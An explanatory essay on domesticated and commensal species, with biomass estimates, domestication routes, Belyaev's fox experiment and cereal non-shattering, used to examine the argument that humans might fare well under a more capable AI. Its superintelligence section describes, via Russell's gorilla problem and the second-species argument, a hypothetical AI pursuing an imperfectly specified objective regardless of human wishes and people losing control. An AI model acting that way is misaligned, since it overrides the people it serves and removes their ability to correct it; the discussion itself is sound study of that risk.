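# Domesticated and commensal species under human dominance, and what they suggest about humans beside a more capable AI

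## The species that multiplied around humans, and the argument built on them

Domesticated species are plants and animals that people manage, while commensal species are unmanaged ones that use human food, waste and shelter. Over roughly the last ten thousand years, people have hunted, fenced out or crowded out most of the large wild animals on the land they use. Meanwhile, cattle, chickens, dogs, wheat, rats and pigeons spread with people to almost every place they settled, and domesticated mammals now outweigh wild ones many times over. The aurochs, the wild ox of Europe and Asia, is extinct, but its descendants, domestic cattle, number more than a billion.

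Neither strength nor intelligence explains which species gained and which lost. Elephants and great apes are stronger and cleverer than hens, but they declined while hens multiplied. This sorting continues in cities, where, according to *Urban evolution comes into its own*, some wild animals die out locally as people concentrate and others find refuge in parks and backyards, while brown rats, house mice and cockroaches travel around the world with people and depend on the places people build. The obvious candidate explanation is each species' relation to the dominant party, meaning the species or agent that controls the conditions in which another lives, breeds and dies. So far humans have held that position. If they build an AI more capable than themselves, they may lose it, and the reasons hens did better than aurochs would then matter a good deal to them.

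### Kinds of relation between species

Ecologists classify relations between species by who gains and who loses. In mutualism, both species gain in survival or reproduction. In commensalism, one gains and the other is more or less unaffected. In parasitism, the parasite gains at its host's expense.

This scheme doesn't fully describe domestication, which involves control and inheritance as well as gain. A domesticated species is one whose breeding and living conditions another species has managed over generations, so that it has changed genetically. Most biologists treat this as a special case of mutualism. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes it as a relation in which one species gives another prolonged support in exchange for a predictable resource or service. This definition doesn't require the manager to be human, and some biologists apply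 the term "domestication" to ants that farm fungus.

Domestication also differs from taming, which changes an individual animal but not its offspring. A wild elephant can be caught and trained to haul logs, but its calves will still need taming.

The remaining terms describe an animal's present circumstances. A feral animal descends from domesticated ones and lives without human management. Livestock are animals that people keep for produce or labour, and a companion animal is one that people keep mainly for its company. Both terms depend on the keeper's purpose, so one species can fall under either. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* (2022) counts a hen as poultry if someone rears her to produce eggs for sale, but not if she is a pet or if one household eats all her eggs, as long as she stays away from poultry farms.

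| Species | Who controls its breeding | What humans get from it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Farmers | Meat, milk, hides, work | Domesticated; livestock |
| Wheat | Farmers, who save and sow the seed | Grain | Domesticated; a crop |
| Honeybee | Beekeepers, in part | Honey, wax, pollination | Mutualist; domesticated in part |
| Household dog | Mostly its owners | Company, herding, guarding | Domesticated; usually a companion animal |
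| Street dog | Nobody | Not much | Domesticated by descent; often commensal by livelihood |
| Rat | Nobody, outside laboratories and the pet trade | Damage and disease | Commensal in the loose sense |
| City pigeon | Nobody | A little pleasure, a lot of droppings | Feral by descent; commensal by livelihood |

Several of these placements are debatable. The rat is hardly a commensal in the strict sense, because it harms humans. *Urban rats have less variable, higher protein diets* connects rats with broad environmental destruction, the spread of deadly diseases and billions of dollars a year in pest control. By ecologists' definitions, that is closer to parasitism. Biologists still call rats commensals, and the looser usage is convenient. It covers any species that lives off another's food, waste or shelter without serving it, even if it does some harm. The labels apply to populations, so one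 species can have more than one. Laboratory and pet rats, for example, are domesticated, because they come from stocks that people have bred for generations.

The pigeon is hard to classify because it is both commensal, which describes how it gets its living, and feral, which describes its origin. *Human activities and landscape features interact to closely define the distribution* ranks the rock pigeon among the oldest and most common human commensals. City pigeons also descend from birds that people once bred in lofts, which makes them feral.

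A street dog may have an owner. WOAH's term "free-roaming dog" covers any dog without direct human supervision, whether a family dog that spends its days at the market or a stray that has never had an owner. Conversely, honeybees kept by people remain partly independent. A beekeeper provides the hive and takes the honey, but queens ordinarily mate in flight with whatever drones they meet, and a swarm that leaves the hive can settle in a hollow tree and do well there.

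### The quarrel over the word "domesticated"

Specialists have argued for decades about where domestication begins. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected about fifty published definitions and found nine recurring conditions, including that the change must benefit humans, that humans must intend it, that it must take a certain length of time, and that one party must control or own the other. They kept only two conditions, that the change is heritable and that it occurs across a population. They therefore define domestication as any change in a population's heritable traits that results from interaction with humans.

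Spengler and colleagues' best argument is against requiring that a domesticated species benefit humans. Rye and oats probably began as weeds in fields of other crops, and cats and dogs probably began as scavengers around settlements. If domestication requires a benefit to humans, these species became domesticated only when people found a use for them, however much their bodies and behaviour had already changed. Spengler and colleagues ask whether the rat's status would change if more people started to eat rats or keep them as pets.

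This definition makes domestication a very large category. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the proposal, extends it to feeder birds and body lice. Spengler and colleagues include garden weeds, the peppered moth and humans. They grant that some scholars may feel an emotional difference between a moth and a dog, but reply that a definition should rest on logic. The two also differ in how people treat them, however. People feed the dog, house it and often choose its mate, but they did none of this for the moth, which only changed colour while living near them. The broad definition may serve an archaeologist who has only bones and seeds and cannot tell what the farmer intended. It is less useful for studying what a weaker species gets from a stronger one and what it gives in return. The narrower definition, which includes management, suits that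 question better.

There is a similar disagreement about whether feral populations are still domesticated. *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs* cites them as evidence that domestication can be undone. The entry for *feral* in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, likewise describes feral species as "formerly domesticated". Spengler and colleagues answer that evolution does not run backwards, so a feral population remains domesticated however wild it looks. Both sides can be right, because a feral pigeon still has the genes of a domesticated bird but is no longer managed by people.

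*A workflow to design new directed domestication programs* also places relations with humans on a continuum, from commensalism through loose management of herds or game to full control of food and reproduction. The dispute does not affect this point. Species can start at different places on the continuum and need not move all the way along it. Most farmed fish, for example, never went through a commensal stage.

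### Superintelligent AI, and the fear of a second species

A superintelligent AI is one that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as given in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, covers any mind, artificial or not, that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that machine abilities differ so much from one kind of task to another that a single scale of intelligence does not fit them, and he expects no one moment at which AI overtakes humans.

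Many leading AI companies say they aim to build such a system, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories when the statement appeared that October. The institute's concerns include extinction, but also economic obsolescence and losses of freedom, dignity and control, all of which people could suffer even if humanity survived.

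One common reason for the fear is a comparison with other animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) argues that humans prevail over other animals in any conflict over land because humans are cognitively more capable. If another "species" with superior abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control over the future, and the future will lose most of its value. The last premise is that AI will be that species. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, summarizes this as the advice that chimpanzees "should be careful about inventing humans", and concedes that the logic is far from airtight.

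Russell calls this difficulty the gorilla problem. As the Taipei Times (2024) retells it, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage about 10 million years ago. Humans and gorillas still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans, who have bigger brains, now dominate the world they both live in. In Russell's version, people give a highly competent system a fixed, imperfectly specified objective, and the system pursues it regardless of what else they wanted. The system doesn't have to be hostile to do this, much as people take forest from gorillas without bearing them a grudge.

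AI Impacts also lists objections. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. Human power may also come less from the individual brain than from culture, the capacity to store knowledge and pass it on. Both are objections to the link between intelligence and dominance. People who argue from domesticated and commensal species do not need to reject that link. They grant that humans may end up subordinate, but dispute that losing control would mean losing most of what matters. Humans came to dominate dogs as well as gorillas, and dogs have multiplied.

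### The argument in numbered premises

1. Species far weaker and less intelligent than humans increased under human dominance.
2. They increased because humans found them useful, tolerated them or liked them.
3. A more capable AI could find humans useful, tolerate them or like them.
4. What happened to those species counts as faring well.

Therefore a world that AI dominates need not be bad for humans.

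"Need not be bad" means only that a good outcome is possible, and a single convincing case might establish that. Anyone who draws comfort from the argument needs it to show that a good outcome is likely, which would require much stronger premises.

Premise 1 is true of cattle and rats, but they are a selected group. Charles Reed, who studied early animal domestication, wrote for the Penn Museum that the interesting problem was how many birds and mammals could have become domestic and how few did. He thought most social mammals would have been suitable. But keeping and breeding a new animal was hard work at first, and a farmer who already had sheep, goats, pigs and cattle had little reason to start again with gazelles. It is therefore unclear whether the successful species are evidence of what a species should expect under another's dominance, if it does not know in advance whether it will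 be one of them.

Premise 2 raises the question of whether each species survived because it was useful, tolerated or loved, and what happened to it when that reason no longer held. These are different grounds for survival, and they may not be equally secure. The horse was useful until engines took over its work, and its numbers then fell. "Tolerated" overstates how people treat an animal they spend billions trying to destroy. *How being synanthropic affects the gut bacteriome and mycobiome*, a comparison of two mouse species, summarizes the tradeoff for commensals, which get steadier food, fewer predators and a wider range but suffer more infections and more deaths at human hands.

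Premise 3 moves from humans to a different kind of agent. Cows turn grass into milk, which people cannot do for themselves. It is unclear what humans would supply that a far more capable AI could not produce with fewer resources, counting what it must give up to keep each additional human alive. Pigeons live on scraps people leave behind, and an AI might or might not leave comparable scraps of land and energy. People keep dogs out of an affection with its own history in human life. Whether an AI would keep humans as pets depends on whether a similar affection would form in it, or whether its makers could put it there.

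Premise 4 depends on what "faring well" means. Reproductive success is the number of descendants or gene copies an organism leaves, whatever their lives are like. Welfare is how well an individual's life goes for that individual, and WOAH defines it for animals as their physical and mental state in relation to the conditions in which they live and die. A hen in a battery cage belongs to one of the most numerous bird populations there has ever been, but the size of that population doesn't measure her welfare, and she cannot spread her wings. A well-fed dog with a kind owner is a harder case, because the owner can still have it neutered, sell it or have it put down. Freedom and control are among the things the Future of Life Institute fears humans would lose.

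## How much livestock, crops, people and wild animals weigh

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes (Mt) in 1850, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. It estimates that the combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals has since grown to about 1,100 Mt, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. A group's biomass, the total weight of its living organisms, is a better test of premise 1 (that species far weaker than humans increased under human dominance) than a list of extinctions, because a species can lose nearly all its members without dying out. Only about 2 percent of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, but marine mammal biomass has fallen by about 70 percent.

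People became more numerous and about 30 percent heavier on average, and humanity's total weight rose from about 50 to 420 Mt, according to Pinnock (2025), in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*. The total weight of domesticated mammals grew fivefold.

Reports of the study give different figures for how much the total weight of wild mammals fell. Nature Asia gives "more than half", while Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives about 70 percent, from 200 to 60 Mt. Both fit the paper's own wording, "more than 2-fold", but the vaguer figure is safer. Marine mammals fell from about 130 to 40 Mt, largely because of industrial whaling, and wild land mammals from about 50 to 20 Mt. But the team had historical population estimates for only 37 large land species out of about 6,400, as Pinnock reports, and assumed smaller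 species had held steady. If small mammals declined too, the true loss was greater.

The wild share of mammal biomass fell from about half to about 5 percent, mostly because the combined mass of humans and livestock grew. Had wild mammals stayed at 200 Mt, they would make up only about 15 percent today. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) attributes the growth to synthetic fertilizer, fossil fuels, high-yielding crops and cleared land that holds animals at higher densities than they reach in the wild.

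The decline of wild mammals began long before 1850. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that wild land mammals had about seven times today's biomass before the extinctions of the last 50,000 years. They took the older figure from a single 2008 estimate and warned that such values are very hard to estimate accurately. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that the media and environmental campaigners have largely ignored that warning. It also argues that wild herbivores were once denser than people assume. If so, the decline was even larger.

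### How to weigh a species

The present-day figures rest on an earlier census by much the same team, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*. The method is to multiply the number of animals by their mean body mass. Since not every animal is full grown, the team assumed that 40 percent of any wild land mammal population is young and that a young animal weighs half as much as an adult:

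mean body mass = 0.6 × adult mass + 0.4 × (adult mass ÷ 2) = 0.8 × adult mass

The white-tailed deer of the Americas has a greater total mass than any other wild land mammal. The census gives 45 million deer with a total mass of 2.7 Mt, which implies a mean of 60 kg per deer and so an adult weight of about 75 kg.

The data for humans and livestock are fairly good. About 7.95 billion people, averaging 50 kg with children included, weigh just under 400 Mt in total. For livestock, the researchers multiplied head counts from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization by typical weights for each region.

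Wild mammals are much harder to estimate. The team found global population figures for only 392 land species, about 6 percent of the total. These include many of the biggest animals and account for 12 of the estimated 22 Mt. For the rest, the team used a statistical model to predict each species' population density from its body mass, range, diet, taxonomic group and conservation status. The model's typical error for a single species is roughly fivefold, and about tenfold for mammals under a kilogram. These errors partly cancel when thousands of species are added up. The 95 percent interval is 13 to 38 Mt for all wild land mammals and 20 to 80 Mt for marine mammals.

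Compared with 200 Mt in 1850, those intervals allow a fall of about 40 to 85 percent, not counting any error in the 1850 figure. The decline is probably known more precisely than that, because if the estimate for a species today is too high, the estimate for its past is likely to be too high as well.

Some ecologists think the census method is wrong. Santini and colleagues multiplied locally measured densities by each species' range and got 55 Mt for just 158 species. The census team answered in *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) that fieldworkers tend to study animals where they are plentiful, so the measured densities run high. By the rival method, eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia 20 to 1, and there would be ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts have counted over many years. The reply is convincing for these large, closely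 monitored animals, which account for most of the disputed weight. It is less so for bats and other small mammals, which nobody has counted well. But the dispute hardly matters for premise 1, because livestock would still outweigh wild land mammals about ten to one if the wild mammals weighed three times the census estimate.

### Cattle, dogs and poultry

Livestock and pets make up about 59 percent of the world's mammal biomass, humans 36 percent and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's breakdown of the 2023 census. Cattle account for most of the livestock. They weigh about 420 Mt, slightly more than the census's 390 Mt for people, but the 2025 paper's higher figure for people is the same as that for cattle. Domestic pigs weigh about 40 Mt, as much as all whales, seals and other marine mammals.

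Dogs weigh about 20 Mt in total, about as much as all wild land mammals combined. This figure is one of the less certain ones, because it depends on a global head count that includes strays and on an average weight of 22 kg. Our World in Data considers anything from 15 to 20 Mt plausible. Cats weigh about 2 Mt, more than African savanna elephants at 1.3 Mt. Commensal rats and mice, though widespread, together weigh roughly a tenth as much as cats.

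Among birds, poultry make up about 71 percent of the biomass and wild birds 29 percent. Poultry clearly outweigh wild birds, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Bar-On and colleagues estimated the biomass of wild birds in two ways, got 5 Mt and 24 Mt, and used the geometric mean, about 11 Mt. With poultry at about 30 Mt, wild birds would make up 14 percent of the total under the low estimate and 44 percent under the high one.

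All of these weights cover only what is alive at one time, so they understate how many animals farms raise in a year. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, far more than are alive on any one day.

### Crops

The world's crops far outweigh its livestock. Bar-On and colleagues, who measure living things by the carbon in them, estimate that crops contain about 10 billion tonnes of carbon and livestock about 0.1 billion. Crops make up only about 2 percent of all plant biomass, most of which is wood. Total plant biomass has roughly halved since civilization began, largely because people cleared forests, and a wheat field holds much less living matter than the woodland it replaced. The total weight of mammals rose over the same period as people and livestock multiplied.

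The weight of wheat standing at any one time understates how much is grown, because farmers sow and harvest it within a year. Land area and annual harvests are fairer measures. Cropland covers roughly 1.6 billion hectares, about an eighth of the world's ice-free land, and pasture covers about twice as much. Wheat covers more land than any other crop, around 220 million hectares. Maize has the largest grain harvest, about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, followed by wheat and unmilled rice at about 800 million tonnes each. Wild wheats, by comparison, grow scattered across the Middle East and nearby regions.

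### Other measures, other winners

Cattle come first among mammals only by weight.

| Measure | Mammals that lead | Where cattle stand |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Cattle and humans | First, or level with humans |
| Head count | Bats and rodents | Far behind |
| Range | Humans, dogs, house mice, brown rats | Widespread, but mostly where people keep them |
| Number of species | Rodents and bats | One species, or two if humped zebu cattle count separately |

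Bats make up about two-thirds of all wild mammals by head count but less than a tenth of the weight of wild land mammals. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* puts their number at almost 56 billion, about seven for every person. Yet bats don't dominate the planet or owe their numbers to people. Weight favours large animals more than head count does, but it suits a comparison of wild and domesticated animals because it roughly follows how much food a population eats, and so how much of the world's productive land it uses.

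Species counts can also mislead, because the list of known mammal species is growing even as wild populations shrink. The list grows because taxonomists keep splitting old species into new ones. Mammals are only a small part of animal life. Arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) make up about half of all animal biomass, and fish about a third. Antarctic krill, a single species, weighs about as much as humanity. People and their animals dominate large land animals, the ones that compete with people for space, but not animal life as a whole.

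Some wild mammals have also done well. The white-tailed deer has recovered to something like its numbers before Europeans colonized North America. Ten species make up about 40 percent of the biomass of wild land mammals. Four of them are deer that have probably gained from the decline of wolves and other predators, according to Greenspoon and colleagues' 2023 census. People in some areas regard deer and wild boar as pests and regularly cull them. Premise 1 therefore covers some animals that neither serve people nor live in their houses, and that did well largely because people had removed their predators.

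### How few species people domesticated

The livestock weights cover only species that were domesticated, so estimating how likely domestication was requires counting all the candidate species. By that count, it was rare. Under the narrow definition, which requires managed breeding, a generous list has about thirty mammals, including laboratory mice and farmed mink, and perhaps fifteen birds. There are about 6,400 mammal species and more than 10,000 bird species, so the rate is around one in 200 for mammals and lower for birds. However, most of those species were never serious candidates; people had little reason to farm shrews, for example.

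The biologist Jared Diamond made a fairer count in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). He counted only wild land mammals that eat plants, wholly or in part, and weigh more than 100 pounds (45 kg) on average. People had domesticated 14 of these 148 species. Thirteen of the 14 came from Eurasia, which had 72 of the 148. The Americas had 24, of which people domesticated one, the ancestor of the llama and alpaca (Diamond counts the two as a single domestication). Sub-Saharan Africa had 51, and none were domesticated. Of the 14, only cattle, sheep, goats, pigs and horses spread around the world. The other nine, such as the yak and the reindeer, remained more regional.

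Diamond argues that each of the remaining 134 had some disqualifying trait, such as slow growth, a vicious temper or a refusal to breed in captivity. On that account, a species' prospects depended on traits it had acquired for other reasons. If Charles Reed was right that farmers with livestock saw little need for more kinds, its prospects also depended on whether they had already domesticated another species. On either view, a species had little influence over whether it was domesticated.

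People domesticated 14 of the 148 plant-eating mammals on Diamond's list, or a little over 9 percent. The share would be lower if the list included species that had already died out. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kg went extinct, and Bar-On and colleagues count human activity among the causes. If plant-eaters died out at the same rate as the rest, there were originally closer to 300 species, and people domesticated fewer than one in twenty. Many of the lost species died out before anyone farmed, so being useful as livestock could not have saved them.

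These figures measure a species' chance of being domesticated, but a species can also increase without domestication. The white-tailed deer, one of Diamond's 134, is doing well. But the combined weight of wild land mammals fell, and gains by animals such as deer did not offset the loss of elephants, bison and big cats. Premise 1 holds as a claim that some weaker species increased, but not as a forecast for a species picked at random.

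### What became of the wild ancestors

The wild relatives of domesticated animals make a useful comparison because they started with nearly the same bodies and brains. Aurochs, the wild relatives of cattle, are extinct. The last known one died in Poland in 1627, after centuries in which people hunted aurochs and turned their grazing land into farmland, and cattle competed with them for the remaining pasture.

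Horses followed a similar course. The wild horses of the western Eurasian steppe, from which domestic horses descend, are extinct. Przewalski's horse of Mongolia, a separate lineage, survived only in captivity by the late 1960s, and today's herds in Mongolia descend from zoo animals.

Grey wolves still live across much of the northern hemisphere, but they number at most a few hundred thousand, compared with hundreds of millions of dogs. Genetic evidence suggests that the wolf population dogs descend from has died out. The red junglefowl, the main ancestor of the chicken, remains common in the forests of South and Southeast Asia, where interbreeding with village chickens may be the main threat to it as a distinct bird. Wild boar are doing even better. Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) estimate that there are 30 million, including feral pigs in Australia and North America, with a combined mass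 of 1.9 Mt. Domestic pigs weigh about twenty times as much in total.

In each pair the managed branch far outgrew the wild one, which is good evidence that the relation to humans made the difference, rather than strength or intelligence. The comparison also complicates the idea that a species prospered by being useful. Cattle flourished on land that aurochs had grazed, so demand for cattle helped drive the remaining wild aurochs to extinction.

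## How wild species became domesticated

In 2012 the archaeologist Melinda Zeder described three routes to domestication. On the commensal route, animals come to human settlements for food. On the prey route, hunters start to manage the herds they live off. People hunted aurochs for meat, for example, long before anyone herded them. On the directed route, people capture wild animals in order to domesticate them. According to *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?*, the commensal and prey routes involve more stages than the directed one, so there are more points at which they can fail.

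### Dogs, cats and chickens: the commensal route

Larson and Fuller (2014), in *The Evolution of Animal Domestication*, suggest that some wolves began to follow bands of hunter-gatherers and live partly off their leftovers. The wolves least inclined to flee or attack would have got the most food. One population of North American wolves similarly follows caribou. It differs genetically from the forest wolves it meets for part of each year, even though the two sometimes interbreed. A population of wolves could therefore have adapted to life around people without a physical barrier separating it from other wolves.

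Archaeologists once used the shape of skulls and jaws to identify dogs more than 30,000 years old. DNA later showed that several of these animals were wolves from populations that have since died out. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the oldest dog confirmed by a genome lived about 15,800 years ago at Pınarbaşı in Türkiye. The previous record was about 10,900 years. The paper also identifies a 14,300-year-old dog from Gough's Cave in England. The two dogs were more alike genetically than the people at the two sites were, which suggests that dogs passed from one human group to another.

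Where dog domestication began is still unknown. Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, tested 216 sets of remains and could tell dog from wolf in 141. At the Kesslerloch site in Switzerland, they identified 62 wolf remains and one dog, which lived 14,200 years ago. That dog shared ancestry with later dogs around the world, so early European dogs did not come entirely from a separate domestication. A genome cannot show whether a particular wolf was tame.

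In the traditional account of cat domestication, mice around the first grain stores drew wildcats into Near Eastern villages, and farmers then took cats to Europe 6,000 to 7,000 years ago. De Martino, De Cupere and colleagues analysed 87 ancient and modern cat genomes in *The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe* and found that domestic cats did not arrive with those farmers. They came from North Africa only about 2,000 years ago, probably on ships, according to *Later than expected*, a 2025 report from LMU Munich. The findings change the time and place of domestication, but the researchers still think that rodents and fish waste drew wildcats to ports and grain-growing settlements.

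A species can also live beside people for thousands of years without being domesticated. In China, leopard cats, a small wild species, lived around settlements from at least 5,400 years ago until about 150 CE but never became fully domesticated, according to *The late arrival of domestic cats in China via the Silk Road*. The earliest known domestic cat in the country dates from about 730 CE, and its ancestors probably came with merchants.

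Larson and Fuller think that red junglefowl, the chicken's ancestors, came to settlements for kitchen scraps, dung and crop waste. Estimates of when this happened differ by thousands of years. *Pan‐3D Genome Analysis Reveals the Roles of Structural Variation* cites a date of about 9,500 years ago, give or take 3,300. The earliest unambiguous chicken bones, from Ban Non Wat in central Thailand, date from 1650–1250 BCE, according to *Ancient DNA unravels the history of chickens in the Baltic Sea region*. *Holocene cultural history of Red jungle fowl (Gallus gallus)* points out that claims of very early chickens in northern China require a past climate in which these tropical birds could live much further north than their present limit of about 25°N. Bones are probably the better guide to when people began keeping chickens, because genetic lineages can separate long before then. But small bones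 survive poorly, so the true date may be somewhat earlier than the bones suggest.

### From hunting to herding, and deliberate capture

People in western Eurasia probably domesticated sheep, goats and cattle between 10,500 and 10,000 years ago. Bones show that by about 10,000 years ago hunters had begun killing mainly young males and letting females live to produce more offspring. People at Sha'ar Hagolan in Israel severely overhunted cattle and pigs before domesticating them. Larson and Fuller infer that people were trying to maintain a shrinking supply of meat, and that this led them from sparing females to guarding herds and finally to controlling which animals mated.

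In an essay for the Penn Museum, Charles Reed argued that domestication could never have grown out of hunting, because a hunter always means to kill. He thought it more likely that people reared captured young, which are docile in most mammals. Animal bones are evidence against so absolute a claim, because they suggest that people spared breeding females and so were already managing animals they killed for meat. But the bones don't show how people obtained the first animals they penned, and some of these may well have been hand-reared lambs.

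Management did not always lead to domestication. Gazelle hunters in the Near East also avoided killing breeding females, but nobody domesticated gazelles. In Libya, people penned and herded Barbary sheep, then gave them up after domestic sheep and goats arrived around 8,000 years ago.

People who already had livestock could imagine a domestic version of a wild animal. They domesticated horses and donkeys by this directed route, chiefly for transport. In *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 BCE in Eurasia* (2024), Librado and colleagues found that around 2200 BCE horse generations became shorter and close relatives were mating, both signs that breeders had taken control. Control could be loose even on this route. African donkey owners do little to manage breeding, according to *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs*.

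Most of today's domestic species took the directed route within the last few hundred years. All pet golden hamsters descend from one brother and sister taken from the Syrian Desert in 1930. Some species followed more than one route. *The origins of the domesticate brown rat (Rattus norvegicus)* describes how brown rats lived off human food for a long time before people caught and bred them.

### Selection with and without a breeder

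Animals differ in how close they let people come. Around a camp, those that tolerate people nearby eat more and raise more young. In a pen, people are likely to eat the animals that charge or bolt and keep the calm ones. If some of this difference is inherited, the next generation is calmer on average, whether or not anyone intended it. Artificial selection, in which humans decide which individuals breed, can then speed up the change.

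The breeder's equation gives the size of the change:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between a trait's average among the animals that breed and its average in the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on to their offspring. R, the response, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

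Suppose that the animals in a population run away when a person comes within 100 metres, on average, and that those that breed run at an average of 80 metres. S is then −20 metres. With a heritability of 0.35, R is 0.35 × −20 = −7 metres, so the next generation runs at an average of 93 metres. If S and heritability stay the same, the average falls to 30 metres in ten generations. If a breeder instead picked animals whose average distance was 40 metres shorter than the population's in each generation, it would fall to 30 metres in five.

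Much weaker selection would also work, given time. If the animals that bred let people come only one metre closer than average, the same fall of 70 metres would take 200 generations. At three years per generation, that is 600 years, which is short by archaeological standards.

Interbreeding with wild animals limits how far a domesticated population can diverge from them. If a tenth of the parents in each generation are wild, each generation loses about a tenth of the difference that has built up. The difference then stops growing at a little over 3 metres with selection of one metre, but can reach 60 or 70 metres with selection of 20 metres. Larson and Fuller report that interbreeding with wild relatives was common for a long time in horses, donkeys, goats, sheep and pigs. This suggests that selection for tolerance of people was fairly strong, or that something kept the animals partly apart,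 such as a different way of life or people controlling their mating. *Ancient Genomics Reveals the Origin, Dispersal, and Human Management* reports that pigs in northern China had lost genetic diversity and showed signs of inbreeding, perhaps because people managed them more tightly as early as 3,000 BCE.

### The farm-fox experiment and the "domestication syndrome"

In 1868 Charles Darwin noted that domestic mammals of unrelated species share traits such as patchy coats, floppy ears, curled tails, short snouts and docility. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness alone could produce all of them.

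Belyaev began testing the idea in Novosibirsk in 1959, with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. The staff bred only the tamest foxes, about a fifth of the females and no more than a twentieth of the males. They gave the foxes no training and limited their contact with people, so that tameness would reflect inheritance rather than experience.

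The tamest class of pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. These pups made up 18 percent of the tenth generation, 35 percent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations. Trut estimated that about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes reacted to people was genetic, which is the heritability used in the example above.

The other traits changed less consistently. White patches appeared in 12.4 percent of the selected foxes and 0.7 percent of ordinary farm foxes, and curled tails in 9.4 and 0.8 percent. Floppy ears, the trait popular accounts emphasize most, remained very rare among the selected foxes, at 0.23 percent compared with 0.17 percent of ordinary farm foxes.

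Lord, Larson and colleagues challenged the experiment in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). The experiment's founding foxes came from a stock that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred since the late nineteenth century. Photographs taken there in the 1920s show tame foxes with white patches. Greger Larson, one of the critics, had described the experiment with Fuller in 2014 as a re-creation of the syndrome. Trut and colleagues rejected the criticism in a published reply. The comparison with ordinary farm foxes partly supports them because, though the traits were not new, some became much more common in the tame line. Inbreeding and chance could account for some of that increase, since few males bred.

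The leading explanation of the syndrome involves the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that later form pigment cells, parts of the face and the glands that release adrenaline. Selection for calm animals might favour weaker development of these cells and so also change coats and snouts. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* followed wild mice that lived in a barn and had grown used to people. White patches became more common and heads became shorter, though nobody chose which mice bred. According to the same study, the traits are not universal among domestic mammals. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, argue that several changes in how animals reproduce under human care explain the pattern better than any single cause.

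The foxes are strong evidence that breeders can make a wild species tame within a few decades, but much weaker evidence that the other traits of the domestication syndrome come with tameness. Domestic mammals have traits from a common list, but few species have all of them, and no one has shown that a single mechanism links them.

### How cereals lost the ability to sow themselves

When an ear of wild wheat ripens, it breaks apart and drops its seeds. A few plants have mutations that keep the ear whole. Those plants do badly in the wild, but a person who cuts ripe ears and carries them home collects more seed from them than from plants whose ears break apart. If people sow part of that harvest, plants with whole ears become more common.

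Suppose non-shattering plants make up 1 percent of a field, and reapers recover 95 percent of their seed but only half of the seed from shattering plants. The next sowing contains 0.95 parts of non-shattering seed to 49.5 parts of shattering seed, so the non-shattering share rises to 1.9 percent. At that rate it would pass half within eight years. Charred remains at early farming sites suggest that the change actually took well over a thousand years. People may have slowed it by harvesting before the ears were fully ripe, beating loose seeds into baskets or topping up their stocks from wild stands, all of which weaken the selection.

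*Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* explains that sowing and storing seed also selected for larger seeds and for the loss of dormancy, the delay before a seed sprouts. Dormancy helps wild plants by spreading the risk of a bad season, but a seed that sprouts late in a field misses the harvest.

Together these changes made cereals dependent on people. Seeds that stay on the ear fall in a clump, where animals eat them or the seedlings crowd one another. In 1882 researchers at Rothamsted in England left part of a wheat field unharvested and let it seed itself. After four years only a few stunted wheat plants remained among the weeds. But cereals can lose this dependence. Some weedy rice descends from cultivated rice and has evolved shattering again.

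### Who started the process

The archaeologist David Rindos argued in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984) that domestication can happen without either species intending it. He described it as coevolution, in which two species change in response to each other, as ants and the acacias they defend have done. People who eat wild plants scatter some of the seeds and protect some of the plants. Plants that do well under this treatment become more common near people, and people come to rely on them. Eventually, people clear and weed land to get more food from these plants, and those that grow best in fields spread.

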